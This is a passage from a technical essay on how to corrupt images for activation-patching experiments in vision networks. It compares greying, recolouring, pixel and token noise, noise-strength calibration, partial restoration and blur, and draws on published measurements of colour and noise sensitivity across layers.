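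This also means that the ordinary model failed on tasks it could, in principle, have done without colour. It may have learned to rely on colour anyway, or grey images may have been too unfamiliar. We can't tell which from the size of the gap, and the same doubt applies to image classifiers. Only about 1% of the images that Geirhos and colleagues prepared from ImageNet's training set were already grey, so networks trained on that set have had some exposure to grey photographs, but not much.

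*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for pictures and for their grey copies. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, was about 0.90 in one collection of images and 0.89 in another, which the paper calls a relatively small displacement. Even a small displacement can matter a great deal if it lies along the direction that separates two answers.

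A small gap makes recovery fractions unstable. A researcher can weaken greying by mixing the grey copy with the original, but cannot strengthen it to widen the gap, because a fully grey image has no colour left to remove. The researcher can instead keep only the images that greying hurts, as in step 3 of the procedure above. With a loss of 4.81 points, 1,000 images would yield a net loss of about 48 correct answers, which is enough for a small experiment. The recovery map then describes images for which colour mattered, and probably also images that the network was already close to getting wrong.

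### How colour units change with depth

Several studies have measured how much the units in each layer respond to colour. Their results can be compared with patching results, but the studies don't test whether the network's answer depends on that response.

For each unit in the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues averaged the image patches that most strongly activated it (up to 100). They counted a unit as colour-selective if the colours in its average image varied along a direction far from the grey axis, which runs from black to white. About 40% of units qualified in the first layer, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper ones.

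The share of colour-selective units falls in the deeper layers, but their estimated number rises because the layers get wider. The first layer has 96 units, the second 256 and each of the others 512, so these percentages correspond to roughly 38, 77 and 100 colour-selective units.

The method can also miss sensitivity to colour or find it where there is none. If a unit responds equally to vivid red and vivid green, its average picture may be greyish, making the unit seem indifferent to colour. A unit that responds to the shape of a fire engine will have a red average picture, even if it would respond just as strongly to a grey fire engine.

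In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk ran the same images through VGG-19 and AlexNet in colour and in grey. For each unit, they subtracted its average activation on the grey images from its average on the colour ones. They called a unit colour-sensitive if the size of this difference exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1% of the units in every layer met this threshold.

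This constant share is weak evidence of how colour sensitivity changes with depth. The threshold adapts to each layer, and if sensitivities followed a bell curve, about 5% of units would lie beyond two standard deviations however much colour affected the layer. The average sensitivity fell with depth, which is more informative. But Engilberge and colleagues define sensitivity as a difference in raw activation, which would also fall if the deeper layers had smaller activations.

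A ratio avoids this dependence on scale. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) gives the index as

colour selectivity = 1 − (total activation on grey patches / total activation on colour patches)

A unit whose activations add up to 80 in colour and 60 in grey therefore scores 0.25. The study treats units above 0.25 as highly selective and units below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) applied a similar index to a convolutional version of CLIP's encoder and found a slightly lower share of colour-selective units than is usual in object-recognition networks. They suggest that learning to read text in images may have turned some colour units into pattern units.

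Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement for vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes*. They studied four networks with 12 blocks each. They used an automatic method to label every output unit of each block's MLP with the English word that best fitted the images that activated it most. They then dropped the less reliable labels, which left between 300 and 350 of the 768 units per block, and sorted the remaining words into categories. Colour words were the largest category in the first block of all four networks and had almost vanished by the last block. In the first block of one network, 19 units had the label "green".

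A unit labelled "lemon" may still depend on the colour yellow. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) reports that colour and shape are strongly entangled in the deeper layers of convolutional networks, where units respond to particular parts or objects in particular colours. Engilberge and colleagues found a unit in VGG-19 that responded mainly to yellow buses. Restoring such a unit in a grey run would restore evidence for the shape of a bus as well as for yellow.

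These measurements place most colour responses in the first layers, whereas the 2023 experiment found its largest effects at the fourth layer and at the end. The two results are compatible, since the first blocks may contain colour that only later blocks use. Another explanation is that restoring an attention branch misses any colour information that later blocks take directly from the initial encoding. Much of the colour difference is already in the tokens before the first block, and this kind of patching leaves that part of the hidden state grey.

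The pattern across layers also varies with how a network was trained. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) ran 330 standard colour samples through eleven vision transformers and tested whether colours that people give similar names had similar vectors in the network. The early layers of all eleven showed this match. It declined with depth in networks trained on captions and in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. It lasted to the output only in the two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, a task for which exact colour is useful. Igali and Shamoi present this as an association, because the networks also differed in training data and other respects.

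Dorszewski and colleagues found that transformers had a larger share of colour units after fine-tuning on photographs of birds or blood cells. The network in the 2023 experiment was also fine-tuned, so a map of colour in the original network might not apply to it.

### The yellow of a grey banana

A vision network can still contain information about an object's usual colour after the picture is turned grey. A person looking at a grey photograph of a banana can say that bananas are usually yellow. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether image encoders contain similar information.

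They collected images of 708 kinds of object, each with one usual colour out of ten, and turned the images grey. They also equalised each image's histogram, which spreads its pixels more evenly over the range from dark to light, so that a probe could not predict "white" just because an object was pale. They then trained a linear probe on every layer of five encoders to predict the object's usual colour. The probe never trained on the kinds of object in its test set, so it could not rely on memorising that bananas are yellow.

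At the best layer of each encoder, the probe correctly identified the colour of 40.2% to 43.8% of the objects in grey images. Always guessing the most common colour would have scored 13.98%. The probes scored 33 to 40 percentage points higher on the original colour images, so most of their success there came from visible colour. For most encoders, accuracy on grey images rose from the early to the middle layers, and in several it fell again near the final layer.

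The brightness of the grey images might have preserved some trace of the original colour. To check this, Chen and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which one copy showed the object in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry, and turned both copies grey. A probe for the altered picture's colour before it was turned grey did about as well as always guessing the most common colour. Probes for the object's usual colour succeeded on both copies. The colour information therefore came from what the encoders had learned about objects rather than from traces of colour left in the pixels.

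The usual colour was also partly tied to recognising the object. A second probe predicted what the object was. In the later layers of four encoders, the colour probe predicted the usual colour of that predicted object about 55% to 65% of the time, counting cases where the second probe was wrong. The remaining cases may reflect coarser information, such as whether the object is a fruit or a plant.

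In DINOv2 networks of four sizes, greying images and equalising their histograms lowered the probe's accuracy by about 4 to 5 points more than greying alone. Some of that extra loss probably came from removing brightness cues, as intended, but equalising also alters contrast and texture. In a patching experiment, it would therefore add a second corruption to the loss of colour, unless the clean image received the same change in brightness.

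None of this shows that the networks use the inferred colour. Chen and colleagues also asked three vision-language models for the colour of the object in each grey image, where the correct answer was "gray". The models answered correctly only 14.9% to 23.4% of the time. One reason may be that they inferred a colour from the object, but a model may also just produce some colour words more often than others.

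This means that both runs used for patching may contain "yellow". In the colour run it comes from the pixels and the object, and in the grey run it comes from the object alone. Patching will therefore tend to miss a block that infers yellow from the shape of a banana. This probably matters little when the task is to name the object, because the network needs some evidence of what the object is before it can infer the colour. It matters much more when the task is to name the colour.

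### Changing colour instead of removing it

One way to avoid this is to change the object's colour instead of removing it. If a yellow banana is made blue, the corrupted image is still in colour, like ordinary training images. The researcher can also match the brightness of the two versions pixel by pixel, so that they would be identical in greyscale. The blue banana is still unusual because of its colour, but colour is the cue under study.

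*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used such pairs with nine vision-language models, and patched activations between the runs on the standard and recoloured images. Patching only the text tokens changed the answer in 0 to 2% of cases. Patching only the image tokens had 97 to 101% of the effect of patching all the tokens in most of the models named, but 70% in Qwen2-VL. Patching all the tokens at one layer is close to guaranteed to transfer the answer, for the same reason as patching whole hidden states in a vision transformer. The difference between patching text and image tokens is informative because it shows that the decisive colour information was still mainly in the image tokens at the layer tested.

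Greying an image compares colour with no colour, so it can reveal blocks that use colour in any form, for example to separate an object from its background. Recolouring compares one colour with another, so it can miss some of these blocks. A block that uses the contrast between a banana and a table may work equally well whether the banana is blue or yellow, in which case patching between the two images would not reveal it.

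## Adding noise and choosing the strength

Greying removes little besides colour, but the gap it produces is often small, and a researcher can't increase it by greying the image further. Noise can be as strong as the experiment needs, but it damages most cues at once. The 2023 post on the deer network proposed using noise to find out which layers matter in general, and the lack of precision is acceptable for that purpose.

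### Noise in pixels and noise in tokens

Additive Gaussian noise changes every pixel value by a random amount:

noisy value = original value + σ × z

Each z is a separate draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The corruption strength is σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. About two thirds of the values move by less than σ, and about one in twenty by more than 2σ.

How strong a given σ is depends on the scale of the pixel values. Noise of 0.1 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1 equals noise of 25.5 on values that run from 0 to 255. Most networks rescale the pixels before the first layer, which changes the scale again. If that step divides by 0.25, noise of 0.1 added after it equals noise of 0.025 added before it.

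Drawing noise separately for the red, green and blue channels produces coloured speckle, which interferes with colour as well as fine detail. Adding the same random value to all three channels of a pixel makes the speckle grey and preserves the differences between the channels. An experimenter who wants to compare noise with greying should choose between these methods deliberately.

Strong noise also lowers contrast if the software clips values outside the permitted range. At σ = 0.3, half the noisy values for a black pixel are negative and are set to 0, so black areas rise to an average of 0.12, and white areas fall by the same amount. Feeding the network the unclipped values avoids this.

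Researchers can also add the noise to the tokens, after the network has encoded the patches. Meng and colleagues did this with word vectors, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* does it with the vectors for image patches. Pixel noise reaches the tokens through the same weights as the picture, so some channels receive much more of it than others. For example, a channel that computes the average brightness of a 16-by-16 patch receives a sixteenth of the pixel noise. Noise added directly to the tokens usually has the same standard deviation in every channel, including channels that hardly vary from one photograph to another.

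Token noise can also obscure a patch's position in the image. Meng and colleagues added noise to vectors that already included position information, so it corrupted both the word and its place in the sentence. Pixel noise doesn't change a vision transformer's position information.

Token noise is easy to confine to part of the input, such as the tokens over the deer, and the choice of tokens affects what patching finds. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching found at most one of them when the noise was on the second "John", but all three when it was on the first "John" and on "Mary".

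### What filters do to noise

A filter computes a weighted sum of pixels. If the noise in each pixel is independent, then

noise in the output = σ × √(sum of the squared weights)

Averaging nine pixels gives each a weight of 1/9. The squared weights add up to 9/81, whose square root is 1/3, so averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by 3. Subtracting one pixel from its neighbour uses weights of 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. This multiplies the standard deviation by √2, an increase of 41%, because the errors in the two pixels are as likely to add as to cancel.

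Suppose σ is 0.1, neighbouring hairs in the deer's coat differ in brightness by 0.05, and the coat differs from the grass by 0.4. The output of a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels then contains noise of 0.14, nearly three times the contrast between hairs but only about a third of the step at the outline. A larger edge filter could average three pixels on each side of the outline before subtracting, which would reduce the noise to 0.08, a fifth of the step. Averaging over the same distance across the hairs would remove them along with the noise.

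Independent pixel noise obscures fine detail more than broad forms. Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies from place to place, so fine detail has a high frequency and broad forms have a low one. In natural photographs, the amplitude of this variation falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, while the noise is equally strong at every frequency. If the image has an amplitude of 100/F at F cycles per image, and the noise has an amplitude of 2 at every frequency, the noise is stronger than the image above 50 cycles per image. Doubling the noise amplitude lowers that limit to 25 cycles per image.

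Noise masks fine detail first, then coarser structure as its strength rises. Because different cues survive at different strengths, the layers that matter under weak noise may differ from those that matter under strong noise.

A network may still detect a pattern that noise masks but doesn't remove. For example, even where noise hides each faint stripe on a zebra's flank locally, a layer that pools evidence over a large area may detect the stripes because they repeat across the whole flank.

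In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared independent pixel noise with spatially correlated noise that has the 1/frequency spectrum of natural images. Correlated noise forms blobs of many sizes. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels hardly reduces it, because the noise tends to make all nine brighter or all nine darker.

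One study tested eight convolutional networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. It measured strength on a scale from 1 for an intact image to 0 for pure noise, and found the level at which accuracy fell to 50%. For people, this level was 0.255 with pixel noise and 0.315 with correlated noise, so they tolerated pixel noise better. For the networks, it was 0.535 with pixel noise and 0.446 with correlated noise, so they needed a much clearer image than people did. Seven of the eight networks tolerated pixel noise less well than correlated noise.

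Jang and colleagues had not expected pixel noise to be the harder kind of noise for networks, since local averaging should weaken it. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* raises the possibility that standard convolutional networks handle noise badly because they rely heavily on fine texture. This would fit the arithmetic above, since a network that depends on the highest frequencies is the first to lose the information it uses.

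### What a noise experiment can answer

If restoring a block's attention branch closes much of the gap that noise caused, the branch carried information that the noise had disturbed and that the answer depended on. That information could have been about fur, an edge, a patch of colour or the shape of an ear. A recovery map for noise can therefore indicate where the network processes image evidence in general, but not which layer handles a specific cue. It can also provide the comparison that the 2023 colour experiment lacked.

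Patching is a poor way to find layers that resist noise. An attention branch that filters out noise perfectly has the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it changes nothing and its recovery fraction is 0. The block that detects the deer's legs equally well in colour and in grey has a recovery fraction of 0 for the same reason.

One could test whether a part protects the network against noise by removing its output from both the clean run and the noisy run. If the removal lowers the score much more in the noisy run, the part may be helping to resist noise. This isn't conclusive, since a network already close to an error may be more sensitive to any removal.

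### How noise tolerance changes with depth

Jang and colleagues measured resistance to noise more directly, in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. For each layer, they correlated the activity pattern for an intact image with the pattern for the same image plus noise, then found the threshold noise level at which the correlation reached 0.5. On their scale, a lower threshold means that the layer is more resistant to noise.

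In the standard network, the threshold for pixel noise rose by 0.008 per layer, or about 0.14 from the first layer to the last, so each stage tended to amplify the disturbance slightly. In a version trained on a mixture of intact and noisy images, the threshold fell by 0.017 per layer, or about 0.31 in all. The two versions began to diverge at the fourth layer. For correlated noise, the noise-trained network's threshold barely changed with depth (−0.002 per layer), which would be expected if its improvement on pixel noise came from pooling over larger and larger areas.

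A second measurement gives a different result for the standard network. Jang and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's activity for intact images, then tested it on noisy ones to find the noise level at which it got half the answers right. By this measure, tolerance improved with depth, mostly because later layers separate the categories better even without noise. Noise disturbs activity more in late layers than in early ones, but the category is still easier to read from the late layers. Calling a layer "robust to noise" is therefore ambiguous without naming the measurement.

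Training on noise changed the weights in layers 2 to 17, somewhat more towards the end of that range, so it didn't create one dedicated noise-removing layer either. Layers 1, 18 and 19 barely changed, although image noise is traditionally removed with low-level filters like those in layer 1.

More recent measurements on transformers suggest that tolerance also depends on how later parts of the system use a layer's output. Piórczyński and colleagues averaged the image tokens that three vision-language models pass to their language parts, and trained a linear probe to identify five types of scene from the average. The probe scored 94.5% on intact images and 49.6% under three kinds of noise. Adjusting each channel of the averaged vectors to match its mean and spread on intact images recovered 82% of the loss. Applying the same kind of adjustment to each token separately recovered almost none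 of the correct answers that the models themselves had lost under noise.

The paper's explanation resembles the nine-pixel average. Corruption changes each token differently, and averaging all the tokens cancels most of these changes. The remainder is mostly a common shift, which is easy to correct. The language model uses the tokens individually, so the changes don't cancel. The scene types came from clustering the models' own activations for all the images, which inflates the probe's absolute scores but probably not the difference between averaging the tokens and using them individually.

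### How the size of the gap affects the error

Suppose a network assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.90 on intact images, 0.82 on grey ones and 0.20 on noisy ones. The gap is 0.08 for greying and 0.70 for noise. An error of 0.02 in the restored score is a quarter of the first gap and about 3% of the second. If a block's true recovery fraction is 0.30, the measured value could fall anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55 in the grey experiment, but only between 0.27 and 0.33 in the noise experiment.

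Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so the grey experiment would need (0.70/0.08)², or about 77 times as many images, to reach the same precision. This is probably an overestimate, because a grey run usually differs less from its clean run and so varies less, but the order of magnitude explains why researchers like strong corruptions.

Noise can also be too strong. Once a network is guessing, more noise can't lower its score but still moves its activations further from their clean values. Suppose σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.6 both reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.10. Restoring one branch might raise it to 0.40 at σ = 0.3 but only to 0.12 at σ = 0.6, because too much else is damaged for the branch to help much. Its recovery fraction would fall from 0.375 to 0.025, although the gap between the clean and noisy scores is 0.80 in both cases.

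Stronger corruption can also hide more effects when the score is a probability, because a probability cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name in their sentences, GPT-2 small's average probability for the right answer fell from 0.481 to 0.129, and the two heads that make that answer less likely were still detectable from changes in probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable.

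Dividing by a score near the floor causes a different problem. For arithmetic questions, Zhang and Nanda tried an earlier measure that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its value on the corrupted input. A rise from 0.13 to 0.18 gives 0.38, while an equal rise from 0.001 to 0.051 gives 50. Swapping the numbers in the question left very small probabilities, and the measure produced an extremely sharp peak, which Zhang and Nanda attribute mainly to the tiny denominator. The recovery fraction avoids this problem because it divides by the gap instead, but it is unstable near the ceiling, where the gap is small.

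The choice of score also matters when the network's performance is near its ceiling. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that log probability barely rises once the right answer is the top guess, even if the network's confidence can still grow a lot. Weak corruptions are therefore easier to study with the logit difference.

### Calibrating the strength

The following procedure works for any corruption with an adjustable strength, including blur.

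1. Fix the images and the score before looking at any restoration. If the set of images changes with the strength, the maps at different strengths won't be comparable.
2. Do corrupted runs at about ten strengths, from zero up to the point where the score stops falling. Without restored runs this is cheap: 100 images, ten strengths and three noise draws take 3,000 runs, not much more than one recovery map of a 12-block network.
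3. Plot the average score against the strength, along with its spread across images. Mark the clean score and the score on pure noise.
4. Choose at least three strengths between these limits, for example where the score has lost a quarter, half and three quarters of the distance between them.
5. Make a recovery map at each strength, and repeat it with several noise seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random draws).
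6. Compare the ranking of the layers across strengths and seeds. Report a layer that leads at only one strength as a result about that strength.

The noise strengths should be closest together where accuracy falls fastest. Most of the networks that Jang and colleagues tested lost their accuracy abruptly between 0.6 and 0.4 on the scale from pure noise to intact image, so steps of 0.2 would have skipped almost all of the decline. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies and used its 50% point as the threshold, which is also a sensible middle strength for patching.

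An average curve can hide large differences between images. A noise strength that halves the average score may not affect recognition of a large, high-contrast elephant but may make a small grey bird unrecognisable. Setting the strength separately for each image can make all of them lose about the same share of their score, but the noise then masks different amounts of detail in different images. Reporting results for both shared and per-image strengths seems better than choosing one in advance.

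Step 3 includes pure noise because networks often favour one category when classifying it. Under heavy pixel noise, the networks in Jang and colleagues' study tended to classify images as "hare", "cat" or "couch". A network that favours "cat" would label a photograph of a cat correctly however strong the noise became. For their image-by-image analysis, Jang and colleagues excluded images whose category the network strongly favoured on pure noise, and a patching experiment could do the same.

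Accuracy can also understate the effect of noise, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. In tests by Piórczyński and colleagues, noise turned 168 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's right answers on a 765-question multiple-choice benchmark into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points, or only about 113 questions, so roughly 55 answers must have changed from wrong to right. A sweep that records only accuracy would miss about a third of the right answers that became wrong.

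If the ranking of layers changes with noise strength, there are at least two possible reasons. An early block might rank highest under weak noise because it carries fine detail, then fall under strong noise because no usable fine detail remains to combine with it. Or its restored output might persist through later blocks that are lightly damaged but get lost in ones that are heavily damaged. Repeating the test with blur, which removes fine detail without adding noise, would help to decide between these explanations.

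### Matching two corruptions by their gap

Comparing the maps for two corruptions requires settings that do comparable damage. The usual method is to fix one corruption, measure its average gap, and adjust the other until its gap is the same. If noise lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and two blur widths lower it by 1.4 and 2.6, the matching width lies between them. Greying lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.82, so weakening the noise to match it gives both experiments the small-gap problem.

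A benchmark's severity scale is no substitute for this. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs, has 15 types of corruption with five severities each. Piórczyński and colleagues applied all 15 types at the highest severity to photographs of real-world scenes and asked three vision-language models questions about them. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for four of the corruptions.

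| Corruption at severity 5 | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 7.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.4 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Snow | 9.1 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| Lower contrast | 10.2 | 15.5 | 12.4 |

Changing the brightness, also at severity 5, lowered scores by only 0.9 to 4.0 points, so the same severity level can do very different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. A match between two corruptions also applies only to the network it was measured on. Defocus blur and Gaussian noise do almost the same damage to Ovis2-4B but differ by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

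Even for Ovis2-4B, the corruptions match only in average score. Piórczyński and colleagues tried to repair the model's activations by shifting and rescaling them to match their usual mean and spread on intact images. This regained 4.0 of the 10.4 points lost under defocus blur but lowered the score by another 1.7 points under Gaussian noise. The two corruptions had evidently damaged the activations in different ways, even though their score gaps were equal.

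Two corruptions with the same average gap can still cause different failures. An average loss of 0.4 in probability could mean that every image lost 0.4, or that half lost 0.8 and the others nothing. The corruptions may also favour different wrong answers, which matters if the score is the logit difference between the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. It helps to plot each image's loss under one corruption against its loss under the other, and to compare the maps again using only the images where both losses are similar.

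Corruptions can also be matched by how much they change the activations, but two changes of equal size can affect the answer very differently, because the later layers respond strongly to some directions of change and hardly at all to others. If two recovery maps differ under both kinds of matching, a difference in overall strength is a less likely explanation.

### Three standard deviations

In causal tracing, a noise strength of three standard deviations has become something of a convention. Meng and colleagues set σ to three times the standard deviation of GPT-2 XL's word vectors. Zhang and Nanda used the same multiple in their noise experiments, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits* (May 2026) applied it to the standard deviation of the image tokens.

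When the noise added to a token has three times the standard deviation of the original values, it has nine times their variance, so the original accounts for only a tenth of the total variance in each channel. But a token has hundreds of channels, and averaging across them reduces the noise, as it does across pixels. Suppose that a vector has 768 channels, each varying independently around zero with standard deviation s. Its length is about √768 × s, or 28s. Noise of 3s per channel also has a standard deviation of 3s along the direction of that vector, so the vector's length is about nine times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. A layer with suitable weights could in principle still tell which word it was, though ordinary training does not prepare a network to do so.

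This may partly explain why the method is so sensitive to the exact noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing Zhang and Nanda, report that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves hardly any gap to trace. They add that researchers have not used this kind of corruption much recently, particularly because it is sometimes ineffective.

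Meng and colleagues, however, describe their results as robust under different noise configurations. The two claims are compatible if the results are sensitive to whether the noise is strong enough to change the network's answer, but the peak stays in the same place whenever it is. A sweep of noise strengths would show whether this holds for a particular network, and it seems unwise to assume it for a new one.

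The same multiple has had very different effects. It lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points on Meng and colleagues' facts, and by about 35 points, from 0.481 to 0.129, on Zhang and Nanda's sentences. It reduced accuracy to chance in the five vision-language models of *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, which answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present.

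One obvious difference is how much of the input received noise. Meng and colleagues added it to the subject's name, Zhang and Nanda to a single repeated name, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits* to every image token, which leaves no clean part of the picture for the model to use. The networks and tasks also differ, so these three results can't show which difference is responsible. They do show that noise of "three standard deviations" can do different amounts of damage, so a study should report both the noise level and the damage.

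*Dual-Pathway Circuits* measures recovery by the logit difference, which can still vary when accuracy is at chance, so the score may not have reached its floor. Restoring single branches did have effects, but restoring a group together had an effect only 7 to 69% as large as the sum of the separate effects, ignoring their signs. If the noise had damaged the models so badly that no branch could help without the others, one would expect the joint effect to be larger than the sum. Some of the shortfall may come from branches whose effects cancel.

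### Restoring activity by degrees

So far the strength has belonged to the corruption. A researcher can also vary the strength of the restoration, by moving the activations only part of the way back to their clean values:

activation = (1 − α) × corrupted activation + α × clean activation

The formula gives the corrupted run at α = 0 and an ordinary restored run at α = 1. If the activation is a pixel or token with added noise, the formula reduces to the original value plus (1 − α) times the noise. Restoring the input halfway is therefore the same as halving σ, and the sweep over α repeats the sweep over strength. Deeper in the network, the two sweeps can differ because the response of the layers in between is not proportional to the noise.

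Piórczyński and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 200 questions and Gaussian noise at severity 5. They moved all the image tokens together, at one of three depths in the image encoder or at the step that passes the tokens to the language model. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to α at all four places and never fell below the corrupted score. It necessarily reached the clean score at α = 1, because replacing all the tokens at one depth replaces the whole hidden state.

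Accuracy rose in a straight line as the corrupted activations moved towards their clean values. Other researchers had argued that this kind of mixing can produce activations that the language model cannot use, which would have made accuracy dip or stall along the way. Piórczyński and colleagues suggest that the harm arises when the target is an average or another image's activation, rather than the same token's own clean value. They inferred this from accuracy alone, for one model and one corruption.

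Average accuracy can rise in a straight line even if every single answer changes abruptly. This would happen if each answer flipped from wrong to right at its own value of α, and these values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the 200 questions were typical of the full set, the whole rise also amounted to only about 30 answers, too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Plotting the logit difference for each question would show whether individual answers change steadily or abruptly, and would help distinguish a line from a curve.

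Replacing part of the activity completely gives a different curve from moving all of it partway. In the partial-substitution experiment on the same model, closing half the gap took about a third of the patches or 60% of the channels. The patch and channel curves also had different shapes. For patches, recovery began immediately and flattened later. This would make sense if patches give the language model overlapping information, so that the first clean ones supply much of what later ones would add.

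When channels were restored, recovery stayed near zero at first and then remained less than proportional to the share restored. If the later layers only computed weighted sums, restoring a random fifth of the channels would on average close a fifth of the gap. Apparently, restoring channels helps the later layers only when many channels within the same token are clean. In InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B, however, the curves for patches and channels nearly coincided and rose faster at the start, so the initial flat stretch may be specific to Qwen.

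Random selection might have diluted the effect of a few important channels. To check this on Qwen, Piórczyński and colleagues ranked patches and channels by the size of their clean activations, or by how much those activations varied between images. They then restored them from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Starting with the highest-ranked channels worked somewhat better than random selection, but the flat stretch remained. For patches, no ranking did better than random selection. Neither ranking took the question into account, though, and a question about a traffic light may depend mostly on the patches that show it.

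## Blurring the image to study edges

The 2023 post proposed blurring images to study edges. Blurring also removes fur, blades of grass and most other fine patterns, so a layer that repairs a blurred image could be handling edges or any of these textures. Distinguishing edges from texture requires at least one more type of corruption.

### What Gaussian blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, in which a pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The corruption strength is σ, the width of the blur in pixels.

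Mathematically, an image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Gaussian blur changes only their amplitudes, and it weakens high frequencies far more than low ones. For a wave with f cycles per pixel,

share of amplitude remaining = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

With σ = 2, the factor 2π²σ² is about 79. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels has f = 1/32, so the exponent is −79/1,024, or −0.077, and the blur leaves 93% of the wave's amplitude. It leaves 29% at 1/8 cycle per pixel and less than 1% at 1/4.

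| Blur width | Repeats every 32 pixels | Every 16 pixels | Every 8 pixels | Every 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 98% | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| σ = 2 | 93% | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| σ = 4 | 73% | 29% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, so blur only removes part of it. The step becomes a ramp whose slope at each point is the contrast times the height of the bell curve there. The curve peaks at 1/(σ√(2π)), which gives

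steepest slope = contrast / (σ√(2π)) per pixel

For σ = 2, the divisor is about 5. If the deer's coat differs from the grass by 0.4, blurring reduces the brightness change between neighboring pixels at the edge from 0.4 to at most 0.08. The coat and grass still differ by 0.4, but most of the change is now spread over about five pixels. Hairs that differ by 0.05 and repeat every four pixels differ by only about 0.0004 after blurring, a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. A whisker one pixel wide keeps about a fifth of its contrast.

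Blur removes fine edges and fine texture together, but leaves broad form and colour. Any filter that compares areas several pixels apart can still detect the outline, so patching will miss a block that finds outlines this way. At best, a blur experiment tests only how the network handles sharp edges.

### Corruptions that help to separate edges from texture

**High-pass filtering** subtracts the blurred copy from the original and adds mid-grey. It removes broad form and large areas of colour and leaves fine edges and texture. With σ = 2, it keeps only 7% of a 32-pixel wave but 99% of a 4-pixel wave. The result is a grey, low-contrast picture with a light and a dark band along every strong edge. High-pass filtering can't separate edges from texture either, but it does test whether a block handles fine detail. Such a block should recover much of the gap after blurring and little after high-pass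 filtering, because blurring removes the fine detail that high-pass filtering keeps.

A related method isolates one range of frequencies by subtracting one blurred copy of an image from another. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida did this with several pairs of blur widths in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023). The pair σ = 1 and σ = 2 best preserves waves that repeat about every 6.5 pixels, but reduces even those to 47% of their amplitude, so some of the damage comes from lower contrast. Convolutional networks recognised such images less well than people did, especially at high frequencies.

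**Noise confined to one frequency band** masks what the image contains in that band without removing it, and leaves the other bands unchanged. A regular texture has most of its energy in a narrow range of frequencies, while an edge's energy is spread over all of them, so noise at the frequency of the deer's hairs should hide the hairs much more than the outline. The noise adds its own artefact because it looks like a texture, with coarse blobs in a low band and fine grain in a high one.

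*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used seven spatial-frequency bands, each one octave wide (a doubling of frequency). The photographs were turned grey and their contrast was cut to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. In a patching experiment, the clean image needs the same treatment, or the difference between the clean and corrupted results will include the effect of losing colour and contrast.

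Masking a frequency band with noise and filtering it out can give different results. Subramanian and colleagues found that people depend most on roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Blur of σ = 4 on a 224-pixel image removes more than 99% of the amplitude in that range, yet Yoshihara and colleagues found that people still recognised objects well under that kind of blur. Perhaps people use other frequencies when the band is empty but can't ignore noise inside it. Subramanian and colleagues mention the discrepancy and leave it to future work.

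Phase scrambling is another option, which keeps the energy in a frequency band but scrambles the positions of its waves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used it to prepare training images, and it shifted the networks' reliance on particular frequencies more precisely than filtering did. As a corruption, it would destroy the structure in a band, though the scrambled waves spread over the whole picture as faint clutter.

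**Edge-preserving smoothing** averages only pixels that look alike. The bilateral filter multiplies the usual weight for distance by a second weight for difference in colour or brightness. If the second weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a neighbouring hair that differs by 0.05 keeps 88% of its distance weight, while the grass, which differs by 0.4, keeps 0.03%. The hairs therefore blend together, but the outline against the grass stays sharp.

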